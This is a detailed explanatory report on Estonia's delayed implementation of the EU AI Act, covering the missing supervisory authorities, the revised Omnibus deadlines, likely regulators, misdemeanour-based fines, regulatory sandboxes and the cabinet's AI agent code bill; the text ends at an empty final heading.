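# Estonia's implementation of the EU AI Act

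## What the AI Act requires of Estonia, and by when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies in every member state, including Estonia. Estonia had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities that must enforce the Act and to pass an implementing act, the national law that would give those authorities powers and set penalties. As far as public sources show, it had done neither by early December 2026.

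Many other states were late too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the member states' progress, found that nine had appointed both required kinds of authority by 17 June 2026, including Finland and Lithuania. Another twelve, including Latvia, had done so in part. Estonia was one of the six that had appointed neither, along with Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Greece. In February 2026, Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate (AKI) said in a letter that no implementing act was in force.

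The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies, public bodies and individuals in Estonia without a vote in the Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament. Anyone who sells a prohibited AI system in Tallinn is already breaking the law. Estonia still needs a national law because the regulation leaves administration to each member state. Estonia must have a supervisor with certain powers, but it may choose the consumer regulator, the data protection authority or a new agency for the role. Officials also need a basis in Estonian procedural law to enter premises or impose fines. Article 99 caps the fines, and each member state must lay down the rules for imposing them.

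The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, which determine how much there is to supervise. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level, high-risk AI, includes systems with a use listed in Annex III of the regulation, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It also includes AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems at the third level are subject to transparency duties under Article 50, mainly telling people that they are dealing with AI and marking generated content. Most systems fall into the lowest level and face few obligations.

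### The tasks left to the state

The AI Act takes its enforcement model from product safety law. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market or in use and act against breaches, with powers that come partly from the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019. Member states are largely free to choose who does this. According to the Future of Life Institute, Cyprus gave the whole job to its Commissioner of Communications. Finland divided it among several existing regulators.

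Article 74 limits this discretion by setting defaults. Regulators that already supervise medical devices or other Annex I products remain responsible for those products when they contain AI, and financial supervisors oversee the high-risk systems of banks and insurers. A state may depart from either default if it can justify the choice and keeps the sectoral regulators involved. For high-risk systems in policing, border control and the courts, the supervisor must be the data protection authority or a body appointed under equivalent conditions. Even a small country that would prefer a single AI regulator therefore has to arrange cooperation between several bodies.

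One of the market surveillance authorities must also serve as the state's single point of contact for the Commission, other member states and the public (Article 70).

The notifying authority has a narrower job under Article 28. It assesses, designates and monitors the independent organisations that test or certify certain AI systems. Some biometric systems, and AI in products that already require an outside assessment, need a certificate from one of these organisations before they go on sale. The authority must be free of conflicts of interest with the organisations, and the people who decide on a designation must not be those who carried out the assessment. In July 2026 the EU amended parts of these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). An organisation that wants approval under both the AI Act and a product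 law can now make a single application where the product law provides for one. The authority that handles designations under the product law also handles that application, unless the state names another. Estonia therefore has a default authority for AI in such products even before it decides anything, but not for biometric systems.

Article 77 concerns bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Estonia has named its bodies, and three appear on the Commission's consolidated list. Under the original text, these bodies could request an AI system's documentation themselves. Since the Omnibus, they must make such requests through the market surveillance authority, which must supply the documents or obtain them from the company without undue delay. Until Estonia appoints that authority, the three bodies have nobody to send an Article 77 request to. They keep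 whatever powers of inquiry they have under other laws.

Estonia has two further tasks that need legislation, money or both. It must write its penalty rules and notify the Commission of them (Article 99). Its authorities must also set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies develop or test AI systems with official guidance (Article 57). Estonia may run the sandbox jointly with other member states.

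The European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is a reminder letter from Roberto Viola, its director-general for communications networks, content and technology, to the member states' deputy permanent representatives in Brussels. He sent it on 25 June 2025, five weeks before that year's deadline. Viola asked governments for the list of authorities and the single point of contact, a report on the authorities' funding and staff, and the rules on penalties. In an annex, he also asked them to explain any departure from the Article 74 defaults, cite the national provisions that empower each market surveillance authority, and assess whether that authority's resources were adequate.

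Under the annex, states that would miss the date were to report the steps already taken towards a law, the steps remaining, the expected date of adoption, and anything in their legislative or political situation that might change that date. Estonia's permanent representation forwarded the letter to Tallinn, where the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs registered it on 26 June under reference 7-2/5535 and assigned it to Ott Velsberg in its AI and data unit.

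### What the AI Office supervises instead

Estonia will not supervise some of the best-known AI products, because that job belongs to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office has always been responsible for general-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform many tasks and on which other companies build. The Omnibus widened and clarified its authority over finished systems. The new Article 75 gives it exclusive competence over a system in two situations. The first is when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model it is built on, as with a chatbot that a model developer offers under its own name. The second is when the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine as defined in the Digital Services Act.

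The first of these has exceptions, which national authorities supervise. They cover AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office also generally has authority only over the company that supplies the system. An Estonian employer that uses a foreign developer's assistant to screen applicants is a deployer, the AI Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, and remains under Estonian supervision. An Estonian start-up that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model also remains under Estonian supervision, because the model and the tool have different providers.

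The AI Office must also involve national authorities in its work in Estonia. Before inspecting a company's premises, it must inform the market surveillance authority of the state where the company or its legal representative is situated. If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help, with police if necessary. The AI Office must also warn the national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market. A market surveillance authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request through the single point of contact, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Without appointed authorities, Estonia has no one to make such a request or receive the warnings.

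### The timetable before and after the Omnibus

The original dates below come from Article 113 of the EU AI Act and its articles on individual tasks. The amended dates come from the adopted text of the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Requirement | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of bodies protecting fundamental rights | 2 November 2024 | Unchanged | Passed. Done by June 2026 at the latest |
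| First eight prohibitions; duties on staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Date unchanged; literacy duty softened | Passed. Binding on companies, with no appointed Estonian supervisor |
| Market surveillance and notifying authorities; single point of contact | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Passed. Not met |
| National penalty rules | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Passed. Not met |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Passed. A task for the AI Office |
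| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems | Passed. Binding on companies, with no appointed Estonian supervisor |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Passed. As above |
| Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Passed. As above |
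| National regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Not yet due |
| High-risk systems with Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Not yet due |
| Certifiers already approved under product law apply for AI Act designation | None | 28 January 2028 | Not yet due |
| High-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Not yet due |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged | Not yet due |

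The postponements mostly help companies. Employers and lenders got another sixteen months before the rules on high-risk systems apply. In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, the European Parliament and Council say the rules were delayed because technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to establish their authorities. Governments got an extra year only for the sandbox, and no extension for appointing authorities or writing penalty rules.

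The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so Estonia's lack of appointed authorities matters less than it would have under the original timetable. But the bans already apply, and so do the transparency duties, which the law firm Cobalt singled out in its summary of the Omnibus as still applying from 2 August 2026. Those duties cover ordinary businesses that use chatbots or publish AI-generated images. An Estonian business can break them now, and the country has appointed no authority under the Act to investigate.

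Estonia also has less time to meet the later deadlines than it may appear. An authority must exist before it can open a sandbox, and the August 2027 deadline is eight months away. Certifiers that already assess products such as medical devices may temporarily assess the AI in them, on certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Public bodies have the most time to comply. High-risk systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but for systems intended for public authorities that exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Because Estonia delivers so many of its services digitally, it will need to find out well before then which of its systems count as high-risk.

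### Which ministry is responsible

Responsibility for the AI Act has moved between ministries once. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications used to handle digital policy, but Kristen Michal's government, which took office in July 2024, put justice and digital affairs under a single minister. According to the Future of Life Institute, the economy ministry still represented Estonia at the 10 September 2024 meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their application of the Act. Viola's letter of June 2025 went to the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (hereafter "the ministry").

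Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the cabinet approved an AI bill presented by Liina Vahtras, the Minister of Economy and Industry. The bill amends the Public Information Act so that people can register an "agent code" for software that acts on their behalf. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a shared register in which authorities could look up whose agent they are dealing with. At first it would be open only to individuals, with a limit of one agent each. The bill is about identifying agents, and neither account mentions AI Act supervisors or penalties, so Vahtras's role may not mean that the file had moved back.

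The digital portfolio did not move. In mid-November the website of the Estonian government (Eesti Vabariigi Valitsus) listed Liisa-Ly Pakosta as Minister of Justice and Digital Affairs. Later that month the ministry assessed popular AI applications and warned institutions, companies and residents against three of them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений* (2026). Pakosta also spoke for separate amendments to the same Public Information Act, as Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) shows. These would expand a service that lets people see which state bodies have looked at their data.

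Two ministers were therefore amending the same statute in the same month, so Vahtras's bill is poor evidence of who is responsible for the AI Act. The direct evidence, the register entry of June 2025, is older, but nothing public suggests that responsibility has been transferred since. Most likely, the ministry is still responsible for drafting the implementing act, while the economy ministry pursues a separate AI project.

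## The implementing law and the supervisory authorities

A bill from an Estonian ministry usually starts as a legislative intent document (VTK), which sets out a problem and possible solutions. After collecting comments, the ministry drafts the bill with an explanatory memorandum and sends both to other ministries and interest groups through EIS, the government's online register of drafts. If the cabinet approves the bill, it goes to the Riigikogu for three readings. The president then proclaims the law, and it appears in the official gazette, Riigi Teataja. Ministries can skip the VTK for urgent bills and for some bills that implement EU law, so the law implementing the AI Act may first be published as a full draft.

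No public document shows the implementing act at any stage of this process. In early December 2026, web and news searches under the AI Act's Estonian names (*tehisintellekti määrus*, *tehisintellektimäärus* and *tehisaru määrus*) turned up no VTK, draft or memorandum. Such searches can miss a document in EIS, and the ministry may have a draft that it has not released. The Public Information Act lets officials restrict access to draft legislation until someone approves or signs it. Justice Minister Liisa Pakosta cited that provision when withholding papers on a gender equality bill, according to Daily Baltic's *Pakosta wants equal opportunities bill passed before parliament term ends* (2026).

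The latest official statement on the missing act is AKI's letter of 17 February 2026 (reference 2.2-9/26/445-2) to the Polish data protection site GDPR.PL. In the letter, *Answer to request*, AKI adviser Nigul (2026) referred questions about "forthcoming legislation" to the ministry, which suggests that AKI expected a law but was not preparing it.

Four months later the Future of Life Institute rated the position of Estonia and five other states "unclear". For Estonia it recorded neither a candidate for supervisor nor a draft law. Within the same group, Belgium's coalition agreement pointed to the postal and telecoms regulator as the main supervisor, and Greece expected draft legislation that month.

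### Whether a bill can pass before the election

Estonia elects a new Riigikogu on 7 March 2027. Any bill that the outgoing parliament has not passed by the end of its term will lapse, and the government will have to introduce it again.

In October 2026 Pakosta said the gender equality bill would have to reach the Riigikogu by November to be considered at a normal pace, Daily Baltic reported. By that rough measure the implementing act is already too late, unless the cabinet has sent a bill to parliament unnoticed. The autumn session ends on 17 December and the next one opens on 11 January, eight weeks before the election.

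The Riigikogu can move faster than its normal pace, and the cabinet was still approving bills around 26 November, when it backed Pakosta's amendments to expand the data tracker. But according to Daily Baltic, the ministry had begun work on the tracker in December 2025, so that bill took about a year to prepare. The implementing act would probably take longer, because it has to divide work among several regulators, change the laws they operate under and create new offences.

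It is therefore very unlikely to pass before the election. Coalition talks will take up part of the spring. In 2023, the new government took office six weeks after the March election. The Riigikogu then breaks for the summer in mid-June. Adoption in autumn 2027 looks realistic if officials have a draft ready for the new minister. That would be after the August 2027 deadline for the sandbox and shortly before the rules for recruitment, credit scoring and other Annex III uses start to apply in December.

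### The candidates for supervisor

Estonia has formally chosen only the bodies that protect fundamental rights. No published draft proposes a market surveillance authority or a notifying authority, so who will do these jobs can only be inferred from the AI Act's defaults and from what Estonian agencies already do.

The Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA), which oversees product safety and consumer rights, is the closest thing Estonia has to a general market surveillance body. Its statute, published in Riigi Teataja, also makes it the safety authority for railways, the national authority for cybersecurity certification, and Estonia's contact point for the EU network that enforces consumer law. TTJA therefore has experience with technical products and with its counterparts abroad, whom a single point of contact must deal with constantly. It has less experience with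 discrimination or privacy, which are the main concerns with many Annex III systems.

AKI has the opposite strengths. It supervises the processing of personal data, and most systems that assess people process a lot of it. AKI sits on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) with its counterparts from other member states. In its *Avaldus 3/2024 andmekaitseasutuste rolli kohta tehisintellekti käsitleva määruse raamistikus* (2024), the board recommended appointing data protection authorities to supervise AI in policing, border control and justice, and asked governments to consider them for most other Annex III uses. The board has an interest in the matter, since its members would gain the powers.

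AKI (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon) has started to prepare without waiting for an appointment. Four of its posts are dedicated full time to an EU-funded project for the AI Act and the Data Governance Act, an EU law on sharing data. In its annual report for 2025, the agency wrote that the AI Act and four other EU digital laws were bringing it new roles and responsibilities while it worked under budget cuts, and called this contradiction one of the biggest challenges of the coming years.

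AKI and TTJA are also under different ministries. AKI's statute in Riigi Teataja places it under the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, which is most likely drafting the implementing act, while TTJA is under the economy ministry. If the drafters prefer TTJA, they have to persuade another minister to take on the task and its cost.

Two more specialised regulators would almost certainly take part. Finantsinspektsioon, the financial supervisor, licenses and oversees banks, insurers and investment firms. The State Agency of Medicines (Ravimiamet) supervises medical devices as well as medicines. Both already inspect companies that are starting to use AI or build it into products, and the AI Act makes such regulators the default choice.

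Estonia may be able to appoint a supervisory authority before the election. The agencies' statutes are ministerial regulations, so a minister can amend them without a vote in the Riigikogu. TTJA's statute already assigns it roles under named EU laws, and a minister could perhaps add the AI Act to that list. Estonia could then tell the Commission which authority to contact. The authority would still lack most of the powers it needs, because an agency cannot search premises or fine a company under a ministerial regulation alone.

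### How four AI systems would reach a supervisor

The first two columns below follow from the AI Act. The last is an inference, since Estonia has appointed none of these bodies.

| System | Default supervisor under Article 74 | Likely Estonian supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | None; the state chooses | TTJA or AKI |
| Facial recognition for the police | The data protection authority, or a body appointed under equivalent conditions | AKI |
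| A bank's credit scoring | The financial supervisor | Finantsinspektsioon |
| A medical device that contains AI | The regulator for that type of product | State Agency of Medicines |

Recruitment software is the hardest kind of system to assign to an authority. The supervisor would have to check whether the developer tested the product properly, which is TTJA's kind of work, and whether the software treats women or older applicants unfairly, which is less like what TTJA does. TTJA seems slightly more likely to be chosen, because Estonia needs one authority to supervise every system that has no default supervisor, and most of that job is product surveillance. AKI would keep its powers under data protection law either way. If TTJA is chosen, an employer could answer to TTJA for how it uses the software and to AKI for the applicants' data.

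Estonia has the least choice over who supervises police biometrics. AKI already supervises the police's handling of personal data under the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement, and any alternative body would have to meet that directive's conditions on independence. Appointing AKI would also give it the unusual task of assessing systems that it would later supervise. Under Article 43, when a police biometric system needs an outside assessment before use, the market surveillance authority carries it out instead of a private certifier.

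The AI Act bans law enforcement from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes that a member state may allow by national law. If Estonia allowed any of them, the police would have to notify both the market surveillance authority and AKI each time they used the technology.

The credit scoring default covers systems that regulated financial institutions supply or use in direct connection with their financial services. A bank that scores its own borrowers is a clear case. A company that sells credit scores but is not a financial institution probably falls outside the default, even if its customers are banks. Finantsinspektsioon would then look at how the bank uses the score, and another authority, perhaps TTJA, would look at how the company built the system.

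AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment under EU medical device law. The same applies to software that is itself a medical device. The manufacturer would deal with the State Agency of Medicines, as it does now, and could have one certifier, based in any member state, check the device against both the AI Act and medical device law.

### The notifying authority and the rights bodies

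Because certificates are valid across the EU, the lack of an Estonian notifying authority does little harm to companies that build AI systems. It mainly affects laboratories and certifiers in Estonia that want to assess AI, since they must apply to the authority of their own country. Those that want to assess biometric systems are affected most, because they have no default authority to apply to.

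The Product Conformity Act is the obvious law to amend, because it already lays down the basis for assessing products, accrediting the organisations that assess them, and organising market surveillance (section 1, Riigi Teataja). TTJA or the economy ministry could plausibly be the notifying authority. Giving TTJA both the market surveillance and notifying roles would not be unusual, since Cyprus and Malta each have one body that does both, according to the Future of Life Institute.

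The institute counts three Estonian fundamental rights bodies on the Commission's list but does not name them. Based on their remits, the most likely three are the Chancellor of Justice (Estonia's ombudsman), the Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner, and AKI, but this is a guess that only the list can confirm. Being listed does not make a body a supervisor under the AI Act, so AKI, if it is one of the three, still needs a separate appointment before it can enforce the Act's rules.

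### Finland, Latvia and Lithuania

An implementing act may have to amend several existing laws as well as create a new one. In Finland, the government's bill to parliament, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle EU:n tekoälyasetusta täydentäväksi lainsäädännöksi*, proposed a new law on the supervision of certain AI systems and changes to four existing laws, which deal with product surveillance, the financial supervisor, the energy regulator and the enforcement of fines. The new law took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the EU deadline. It made Traficom, the transport and communications agency, the single point of contact and named four notifying authorities. An Estonian act on the same model would probably amend the Product Conformity Act and the laws on Finantsinspektsioon, medical devices and personal data.

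Lithuania appointed its authorities before it had finished its law. By June 2026 the Communications Regulatory Authority was its market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Innovation Agency was its notifying authority. The Lithuanian government's draft law, *Lietuvos Respublikos įstatymas dėl Europos Sąjungos dirbtinio intelekto akto įgyvendinimo* (2026), sets out the institutions' powers and how they handle complaints and investigate. The Lithuanian parliament backed the draft on 15 October after the consideration stage, which comes before the final vote, according to ELTA's *Numatoma sukurti dirbtinio intelekto sistemos teisinį reguliavimą* (2026). Estonia could do the same if it wanted to have authorities in place before the next parliament takes up the law.

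Latvia's position is closer to Estonia's, though Latvia has published a plan. The Future of Life Institute describes a report in which the responsible Latvian ministry suggests dividing market surveillance among 12 to 14 authorities. The Consumer Rights Protection Centre, the nearest Latvian counterpart to TTJA, would be the single point of contact, and the economy ministry would be the notifying authority. Each sector would keep the regulator it knows, but someone would have to decide which one handles a given complaint. Estonia is about as small as Latvia, and the four examples above already involve three or four regulators.

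### What the gap means for companies and complainants

Since 2 August 2026, anyone who believes that a company or public body has broken the AI Act has had the right to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority (Article 85). Estonia has no such authority. Someone who suspects an employer of using emotion recognition, which the AI Act bans in workplaces, can ask AKI to examine the use of personal data. AKI can act on a breach of data protection law, but without an appointment it cannot enforce the AI Act's ban. A customer whom a shop's chatbot has misled can try TTJA, which would have to treat the complaint as a consumer law case. These routes cover some of the same conduct as the AI Act, but they don't help when a company has broken only that Act, for example by failing to mark an AI-generated image that misleads no consumer and uses nobody's personal data.

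Companies face less scrutiny for now, but no Estonian authority can tell them how it will interpret the rules. An Estonian start-up that believes its product is outside the high-risk category has to rely on the Commission's guidance and its own lawyers. If it sells abroad, it may have to deal with a foreign supervisor before an Estonian one. Finnish authorities, for example, can investigate a product on the Finnish market wherever its developer is based.

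The gap will matter more once the high-risk rules apply. Developers will then have to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened (Article 73). They will also need approval from a market surveillance authority to test some high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox (Article 60).

### The agent code bill

The agent code bill, which the cabinet approved on 12 November 2026, would not fill any of these gaps. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), it aims to make clear whether a person or their AI agent performed an action, and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and tied to a particular human.

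The government announced the plan in June, and Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) was among the early reports. The argument at the time, according to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026), was that people should not have to give a bot their entire digital identity before it could act for them. Estonians use that identity to sign contracts and deal with the state, so an agent with full access to it could do a lot of damage.

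Other ministries and interested parties had 12 days to respond to the draft. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reports that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised it by 19 October. By the deadline, the State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved the draft, according to Daily Baltic.

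The most detailed public criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, explained that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent also needs a way to prove its identity and to sign that is as strong as the electronic IDs people use (the ID card, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID). Ansper warned that security as a whole could fall if agents had weaker protection and their owners gave them broad authority. Cybernetica developed technology behind Smart-ID and so has a commercial interest in strong authentication, but the objection holds, because a code in a register identifies an agent's owner without showing that the agent presenting the code is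 the registered one or that the owner authorised that particular purchase.

Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, argues that the state should regulate agents because people already let them read their email, check their bank balances and pay with their credit cards. She says the code would only help people distinguish themselves from software acting in their name, and would not give a machine its own identity. The ministry first planned to let companies register agents too and to allow several for each person, but it narrowed the plan. The government is to assess how the limited version works before going further.

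The bill went from public announcement to cabinet approval in five months, so the government can move quickly on AI when a minister pushes for it. Because the cabinet approved it in November, the bill has a better chance than the implementing act of passing before the election. Even if the bill passes, registration would not replace any duty under the AI Act. A company whose agent talks to customers would still have to make sure those customers know they are dealing with AI.

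## Fines and regulatory sandboxes

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three ceilings for fines, and Estonia has to write them into its own law. It can add warnings and other non-monetary measures. The last column of the table below shows the ceilings for a small or medium-sized company (SME) with a turnover of €20 million.

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of worldwide annual turnover | Ceiling for the SME |
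|---|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million | 7% | €1.4 million |
| Breaking most duties for high-risk systems, or the transparency duties | €15 million | 3% | €600,000 |
| Giving authorities or certifiers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% | €200,000 |

The maximum fine is either a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Nearly every company in Estonia meets these limits, though a subsidiary usually has to add its parent's figures to its own.

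Somewhat larger companies probably benefit too. Recital 6 of the Omnibus, in Euroopa Liidu Nõukogu's *Ettepanek EUROOPA PARLAMENDI JA NÕUKOGU MÄÄRUS, millega muudetakse määruseid (EL) 2024/1689* (2026), calls for extending the AI Act's concessions for small operators to "small mid-caps" where appropriate. These companies have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff. The Commission's original proposal included the lower ceiling among those concessions.

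Article 99 sets no maximum fine for breaching some duties, including the duty to support AI literacy among staff. Estonia can decide whether to punish those breaches and how severely.

Each member state also decides to what extent it can fine its own public bodies. Section 14 of Estonia's Penal Code exempts the state, municipalities and public-law bodies such as the University of Tartu from corporate liability. Unless the implementing act departs from that rule, a ministry that used a banned AI system could not be fined. The exemption would lose the state little revenue, since fining a ministry mostly moves money within the state budget. But it would leave the supervisor's orders as the main way to make public bodies comply.

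### Why Estonia punishes these breaches as misdemeanours

In most EU countries, a regulator can impose a large fine through an ordinary administrative procedure. Estonia has no general system of administrative fines. It treats a fine as punishment for an offence, and regulators impose it through misdemeanour procedure, which is closely related to criminal procedure.

The Penal Code was not designed for fines as large as the AI Act's. When it took effect in 2002, a company could pay at most 50,000 kroons (about €3,200) for a misdemeanour, according to a legislative intent document on liquid fuel, *vedelkütuse erimärgistamise seaduse ja vedelkütuse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2021). The general maximum for companies under section 47 is now €400,000, still less than a third of what the SME in the table could owe for using a banned system.

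Estonian officials have considered a different system. A 2020 concept paper, *Haldustrahviõiguse kontseptsioon*, proposed a new administrative fine for cases where EU law sets criteria for the penalty, such as a minimum level for the maximum fine or a particular method of calculation. Regulators would have imposed it in administrative proceedings, mainly in finance, competition and data protection.

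In 2023 the Riigikogu adapted the existing system of misdemeanour fines. Section 47(4) of the Penal Code now allows other laws to set fines above the general ceilings where EU law requires them. The amending act, *Karistusseadustiku muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (Riigi Teataja), also bars the courts from substituting another penalty for these larger fines. An individual who fails to pay an ordinary misdemeanour fine, by contrast, can be detained.

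Article 99(9) of the AI Act permits this arrangement by allowing courts or other bodies to impose the fines if a country's legal system requires it, as long as the effect is equivalent. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, goes further and names Estonia in its recitals as a country where the supervisor imposes fines through misdemeanour procedure.

Data protection is therefore the obvious precedent. The Personal Data Protection Act makes breaches of the GDPR misdemeanours and authorises AKI to handle them. In September 2025 AKI announced a fine of €3 million against Allium UPI, which ran the loyalty programme of the Apotheka pharmacy chain, after data on more than 750,000 people leaked. A misdemeanour fine can reach millions of euros if a law provides for it. But the Act took effect only in January 2019, almost eight months after the GDPR began to apply, and AKI could not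 impose the new fines until then.

### How a case would run

The implementing act would first have to define the offences and specify who may punish them. Section 9 of the Code of Misdemeanour Procedure (*Väärteomenetluse seadustik*, Riigi Teataja) allows a state agency to handle a case out of court only where a law gives it that role.

The authorised agency opens the case itself by taking its first procedural step, such as questioning a witness. The company becomes the person subject to proceedings. Under the code in Riigi Teataja, it has the right to know what the case is about and to have defence counsel, and its legal representative can testify on its behalf. After collecting the evidence, the agency writes a misdemeanour report, and the company has 15 days to object before the agency decides.

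The agency has to prove that somebody committed the act and was at fault. Negligence is enough for a misdemeanour, so an employer could not escape liability by showing that it did not know about the ban. Any remaining doubt counts in the company's favour.

Attributing the act to the company is harder. Under section 14 of the Penal Code, a company is liable for what its management, a senior employee or an authorised representative did in its interest or in breach of its duties. Since 2023 it can also be liable for what other people did on their orders, or because the company was badly organised or supervised. This helps attribute acts involving AI, where the decision to switch on a feature may have passed through several departments and an outside supplier.

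EU law may push further in the same direction. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a country may not require a breach to be attributed to an identified person before a company can be fined for it. The court has not ruled on this question under the AI Act, but the same reasoning would probably apply.

The right to silence may cause more trouble. The AI Act entitles a market surveillance authority to a company's documentation and data, and in some cases its source code, but a company accused of an offence does not have to help convict itself. If the same agency inspects a company and then prosecutes it, the defence is likely to challenge the use of anything the company had to hand over. The drafters would prevent much of this litigation by specifying in the law which material the agency may use.

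Authorities also have little time to impose fines. A misdemeanour normally expires two years after the offence ends, and the decision must be final by then, including any appeals. The 2023 act in Riigi Teataja allows other laws to set a period of up to five years, up from three. An AI case may need technical tests and documents from a foreign developer, so five years would be a sensible period for the implementing act to set.

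A company can appeal the fine to the county court, normally within 15 days. The court re-examines the whole case, not just the points raised in the appeal. The only further appeal is to the Supreme Court, which chooses which appeals to hear. Challenges to orders to change or withdraw a system go to the administrative courts instead, so one investigation could lead to two sets of litigation.

### A worked example

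Suppose an Estonian company with 100 staff and a turnover of €20 million runs software on its employees' video calls. The software infers from their faces and voices whether they are bored or angry, and managers see the results. The company is not part of a larger group and has no medical or safety reason to use the software.

Article 5 bans that use. The Commission's guidelines, *Komisjoni suunised määruses (EL) 2024/1689 (tehisintellektimäärus) kehtestatud tehisintellekti keelatud kasutusviiside kohta* (2025), are not binding and call for a separate assessment of each case, but this one clearly falls under the ban. The case would be less clear if the software analysed only the wording of emails, because the AI Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data.

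For an SME with an annual turnover of €20 million, the ceiling is €1.4 million, because an SME's fine is capped at the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover. Large companies are subject to the higher of the two, which at the same turnover would be €35 million, or 21 months of turnover.

The actual fine would very likely be lower. Article 99 requires the authority to weigh factors including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate, and whether the company cooperated. A company that tried the software on one team for a month and stopped when asked should pay far less than one that used it to choose whom to dismiss.

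In early December 2026 nobody in Estonia could fine the company under the AI Act for this breach, because no Estonian law made it a misdemeanour or authorised an agency to punish it. The implementing act could not change this retroactively, because Estonia's constitution forbids punishing conduct that was not an offence when it took place. The company would escape an AI Act fine if it stopped before the implementing act took effect, but could be fined for the later period if it carried on.

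AKI can act under data protection law in the meantime. The company needs a legal basis to process its employees' faces and voices. Consent is a weak basis because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, and the company would struggle to show that its interest in their moods outweighs their privacy. AKI can order the company to stop, with a penalty payment if it refuses, and can also open a misdemeanour case.

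In theory, the fine under the GDPR could be larger. The GDPR's highest maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no reduced maximum for SMEs. This company could therefore be fined up to €20 million, about 14 times the AI Act maximum, although a fine that size would hardly be proportionate.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

An Estonian start-up that is unsure whether the tool it is building to rank job applicants complies with the AI Act can apply to the authority that runs the sandbox, which must decide within three months under Article 58. SMEs take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. If the authority accepts the start-up, the two agree a sandbox plan that sets out what they will develop or test, for how long and under what conditions. The plan can include trials with real users. The authority then gives guidance on the risks and the Act's requirements,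 and supervises the work. It can suspend the testing, permanently if necessary, when it finds a significant risk that the start-up cannot reduce.

AKI must take part in sandbox work that involves personal data. Under strict conditions, Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose to build systems in the public interest, in fields such as health, transport and public administration. This could be very useful in Estonia, where the state holds much of its data in digital registers.

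At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what the participants learned. The start-up can show it to a market surveillance authority or a certifier, which must take it into account favourably. The report does not replace a certificate or guarantee that the product complies. It stays confidential unless the authority and the start-up agree to publish it.

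A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaching the AI Act during the testing. This protection covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for them took an active part and gave guidance. If the ranking tool breached the GDPR, for example, the start-up would be protected from a fine only if AKI had been involved. The start-up would still owe compensation to anyone it harmed.

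For now this protection is worth little in Estonia, since no authority can impose the fines. A start-up would join for the advice and for a document it can show to customers and foreign regulators. The sandbox will become more attractive once an authority can enforce the rules, particularly from December 2027, when the duties for recruitment tools begin.

### What Estonia has planned

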